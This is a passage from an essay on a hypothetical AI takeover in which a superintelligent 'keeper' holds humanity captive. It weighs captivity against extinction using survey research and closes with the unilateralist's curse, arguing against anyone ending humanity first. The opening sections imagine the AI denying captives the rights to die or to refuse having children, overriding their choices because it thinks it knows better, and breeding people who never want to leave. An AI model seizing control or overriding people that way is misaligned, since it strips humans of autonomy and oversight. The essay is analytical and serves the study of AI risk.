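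The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in 1992 that having the option to die can harm a person who doesn't want to use it, because others may start to expect her to justify staying alive. If captives had a right to decline further life, those who needed a lot of care might feel this pressure, particularly if the keeper found them expensive or dull. A captive may also want to die because of something the keeper could easily fix, in which case fixing it would be better than letting her die.

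An AI that values its exhibits has reasons to deny all three rights. A collector may not want to lose specimens, and a researcher would have an unrepresentative group to study if the unhappiest subjects left. Captives refusing to have children would be the greatest threat, because the collection could die out within a lifetime. The AI might also deny the rights out of kindness, if it was sure it knew better than its captives what was good for them.

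The keeper could get around the problem by making the preserve good enough that people wanted to stay and raise families. A superintelligence would need few resources to do this, though it might not suit an AI that wanted to study fear or re-enact a famine. An AI could also breed people who, like Ida, never wanted to leave, and then grant them every right, but those rights wouldn't protect them because the AI would have decided how they wanted to use them.

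### What people say they prefer

Very few surveys have asked people to choose between subjection and death on a large scale. A British Gallup poll came closest during a Cold War crisis over Berlin, when it asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time, which called the question "loaded", reported that 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war over communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer. Among those who chose, about three in five preferred subjection. But respondents could see how people lived under communism, and some who chose war may have hoped that others would survive it even if they didn't. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving all-out nuclear war.

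The Future of Life Institute ran a survey alongside *Life 3.0* that asked people which of the book's twelve futures they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They chose to take part, often presumably because they were interested in the book, so they don't represent the public. The survey also asked only for favourites, so an answer of "Egalitarian Utopia" doesn't show whether the respondent would rather live under the Zookeeper or die under the Conquerors.

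In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. The better respondents expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be.

The team then adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants who chose the latter judged extinction uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

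| Version | Extinction uniquely bad (UK) | Extinction uniquely bad (US) |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterilisation version is the most relevant to captivity because it separates the end of the species from mass killing. In Britain, it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

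The difference between the last two rows suggests that people care about how good the future will be, not just whether there is one. If so, telling them that the survivors' descendants would live in a zoo should make extinction seem less bad by comparison. But Schubert and colleagues tested only a wonderful future, and people might react differently to a terrible one. Participants also didn't have to say whether a bad future would be worse than none. In a post about the research, Schubert (2019) called lay views on extinction "relatively unstable" because small changes to the question had large effects.

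*Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that some related opinions are harder to change. In five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, arguments had little effect on how important participants thought it was to prevent extinction compared with other problems. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought the chance would need to be around 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority.

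People also seem to value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare a future with a million people alive at a time for 300,000 years with one that has a billion alive at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of human life, and participants were told to assume equal happiness. They preferred the longer, smaller future. This preference resembles Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself, and it might make a small, long-lasting preserve look better than its inhabitants' welfare alone would justify. The study doesn't show how much misery people would accept to keep humanity going.

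Recent surveys about AI, like the 2023 AI Impacts survey, tend to treat extinction and subjection as parts of the same danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, found that extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power were among the leading reasons for opposing advanced AI. Respondents could fear all three without having a view on which is worst.

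Even a well-designed survey of this exact question would mostly record how free people imagine captivity. They would probably underestimate how far captives adapt, and they would have to imagine a keeper who might do anything from indulging humans to torturing them. A government could learn from the answers what its citizens dread, but not where the neutral level is, and the answers wouldn't authorise anyone to act for people who disagreed.

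### Deciding before the keeper is known

Anyone who wanted to end humanity to spare it from captivity would probably have to act before the AI took control, when no one yet knew how it would treat people. They would be killing billions of people because of a guess about its motives. Many of those people would never have become captives, either because no takeover would have happened or because the AI would have left them alone.

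There is some case for acting early, because a keeper might later prevent suicide and force people to have children, removing the option of extinction when humanity most needed it. Someone convinced that the AI would torment people forever might reasonably think waiting was the greater risk.

The people most convinced that extinction would be better are not necessarily the best informed. Suppose 100 people each have the means to end humanity, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that they should. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most in favour of acting, who may have made the largest error. They suggested that people in this position should hold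 back when the others wouldn't act, even if they think they should act.

That advice seems right here. Careful people disagree about population ethics, what captives' lives would be like and how bad it is to be owned. Extinction can't be undone if whoever chose it was wrong. Stopping a dangerous AI from being built or from taking control would prevent captivity without killing the people at risk of it.
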